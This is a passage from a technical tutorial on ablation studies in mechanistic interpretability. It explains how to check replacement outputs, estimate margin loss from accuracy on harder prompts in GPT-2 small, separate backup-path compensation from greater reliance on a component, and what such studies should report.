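By default, the check flags distances above 2. This threshold would suit a single number, but a head in GPT-2 small produces 64. If these are normally distributed, even an ordinary output has a distance of about 8, so the check would flag almost everything. It would never flag mean ablation, because the replacement's distance from the average is zero, even if the intact network never produces an output close to the average. It is better to compare a replacement's distance with the range of distances for the intact network's outputs on held-out prompts. A replacement whose distance is well above or below this range is unusual.

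### Comparing the drop with a prediction

The loss of margin on the validation prompts predicts how large the drop on the harder prompts should be. In the constructed example, an ablation that costs 1 logit on the validation prompts should lower accuracy on the harder set from 91 to 75 percent if the component does the same work there. Suppose accuracy instead falls to 40 percent. If margins are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the implied loss is

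loss = s × (z before − z after),

where z is the accuracy expressed in standard deviations on the probit scale. An accuracy of 91 percent corresponds to 1.33 and one of 40 percent to −0.25. With s = 1.5, the loss is 1.5 × 1.58, or about 2.4 logits. For 200 prompts, a rough 95 percent interval runs from 1.9 to 2.8, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference from 1.

Restored sensitivity therefore doesn't fully explain the larger loss on the harder prompts. The network may rely more on the component there, or other components may compensate for its loss on the validation prompts but not on the harder ones. To distinguish these cases, the researcher can repeat the ablation on both sets while holding later components at their original outputs, so they can't compensate. If the loss is now 2.4 logits on both sets, later components had been restoring 1.4 logits on the validation prompts.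 If the loss is still 1 logit on the validation prompts and 2.4 on the harder ones, the network relies more on the component on the harder prompts. A replacement that does extra damage on the harder prompts could also produce this second result, so the earlier checks are still needed.

The calculation assumes that the harder set's margins have a standard deviation of 1.5 both before and after the ablation. If the ablation lowers the margin by different amounts on different prompts, the spread increases. The earlier ablation, whose losses had an average of 1 logit and a standard deviation of 2, lowered accuracy on the harder set to 66 percent. The formula would give a loss of 1.4 logits for that accuracy, instead of 1. The result of 40 percent is less sensitive to this problem, because accuracy below 50 percent means that more than half of the margins are at or below zero. If the margins are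 symmetric around their average, that average must be below zero, so it has fallen by more than 2 logits, whatever the spread.

The estimated loss also depends on the spread of the intact network's margins. A set with an average margin of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.75 also has a baseline of 91 percent, but losing 1 logit lowers accuracy to 50 percent. Someone who assumed a standard deviation of 1.5 would infer a loss of 2 logits and wrongly conclude that the network relied twice as much on the component. A researcher who has saved the margins can compare the average losses directly, without these assumptions. The formula is mainly useful for published results that give only accuracies, where readers have to guess the spread.

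*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) reports a large mismatch. Removing one first-layer head from a circuit in GPT-2 small lowered performance by 4.6 percent on sequences of numerals and by 91.9 percent on sequences of number words. The paper suggests that the network may have backup paths for numerals, but the head may instead do something that only words require. Holding later components at their original outputs on the numerals could help decide between these explanations, since any contribution hidden by backup paths should then become visible.

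A component can also contribute less on the harder set than on the validation prompts. This would be the case if accuracy on the harder set fell only from 91 to 88 percent, which implies a loss of about 0.2 logits. The harder set would then be a poor place to study that component, even if it left plenty of room for accuracy to fall.

### What to report

Readers can judge a drop on hard prompts only if they know how the researcher produced it. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies on six choices, including which parts to ablate, at which positions in the text, and what to replace them with. No two studies made the same six choices. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) adds that researchers seldom report how uncertain or stable their circuits are. A report of an ablation on easy and hard prompts should include the following.

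| Subject | What to give |
|---|---|
| Baselines | Accuracy, average margin and spread of margins in the intact network, for both sets of prompts |
| Damage | Average loss of margin and accuracy on both sets, with the number of answers that changed in each direction |
| Controls | How the researcher matched the random components, the full range of their effects, and the result on an unrelated task with similar margins |
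| Ablation method | The replacement, the prompts it came from, the positions it affected, and a test that the code changed only the intended component |
| Prompt selection | How and when the researcher chose the harder prompts, any filtering by the network's answers, and results for every level of difficulty tested |
| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals, the number of independent templates, the number of components tested, and results for a second kind of replacement |

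Miller and colleagues recommend evaluating the worst case as well as the average, because a circuit can match the network on average while doing much better on some prompts and much worse on others. The simplest way to show this is to publish the intact and ablated margins for every prompt. For one head and 200 prompts, that is only 400 numbers, and readers can use them to recalculate the accuracies, losses and consistency check without running the model.
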